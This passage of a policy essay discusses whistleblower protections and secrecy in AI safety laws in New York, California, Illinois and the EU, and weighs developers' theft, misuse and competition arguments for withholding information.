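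New York dropped its whistleblower clause and a requirement for outside audits during negotiations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The loss of the whistleblower clause matters less than it might, since the state has a general whistleblower law and many of the leading developers' employees work in California. The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act. The chairs who drafted the code thought the existing protections left gaps and asked for a dedicated channel to the AI Office, which opened one in November 2025.

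California's special protection covers employees who report to managers, the attorney general or federal authorities, but not to the press. That limit is sensible for the details of a dangerous capability, but the law also keeps these reports out of public records. If officials do nothing, the act doesn't protect the employee for telling anyone else. Rahul Sagar thought democracies depended on leaks in this situation.

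### Do the companies have a good case?

Developers defend their secrecy by citing theft, misuse and competition. These dangers are real, but each justifies keeping different information secret, and the laws already allow most of this secrecy.

The risk of theft is a very good reason to guard model weights and training code, but no state law requires a company to publish either. Theft is a more relevant concern for the EU code, because the AI Office is collecting detailed reports on the world's most capable models, including plans for the next six months, that spies would want to read. The code provides for secure channels and EU law requires officials to keep the reports confidential, but neither can rule out a break-in. The AI Office could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive parts at the company's premises. Illinois lets companies require their auditors to do this.

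The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold test questions, successful ways around a model's safeguards, and details of where the model helps most with making a weapon. But the laws require only summaries in the public version. The risk of misuse is also a weak reason to withhold most of what an incident report should contain, such as how long the company took to notice the problem and whether it had seen similar problems before.

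Competition is the hardest justification for secrecy to assess, because some information is valuable to rivals for the same reason that it matters to the public. If a company announced that an unreleased model could do most of its research, competitors would learn what was possible and investors might move their money. A company would be at a disadvantage if it were the only one required to announce this. A law that applied to every large developer would reduce the disadvantage, because each company would also learn about the others. The leader would still reveal more than it learned, however, and foreign rivals outside the law would not have to disclose anything.

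A short delay in publication would protect much of the commercial value. A company could tell officials within days that an internal model had crossed one of the company's own danger thresholds, and tell the public three months later without explaining how it had trained the model. Officials would need the power to publish sooner if the risk might materialise within those three months. None of the three state laws requires this kind of announcement about a model that stays inside the company.
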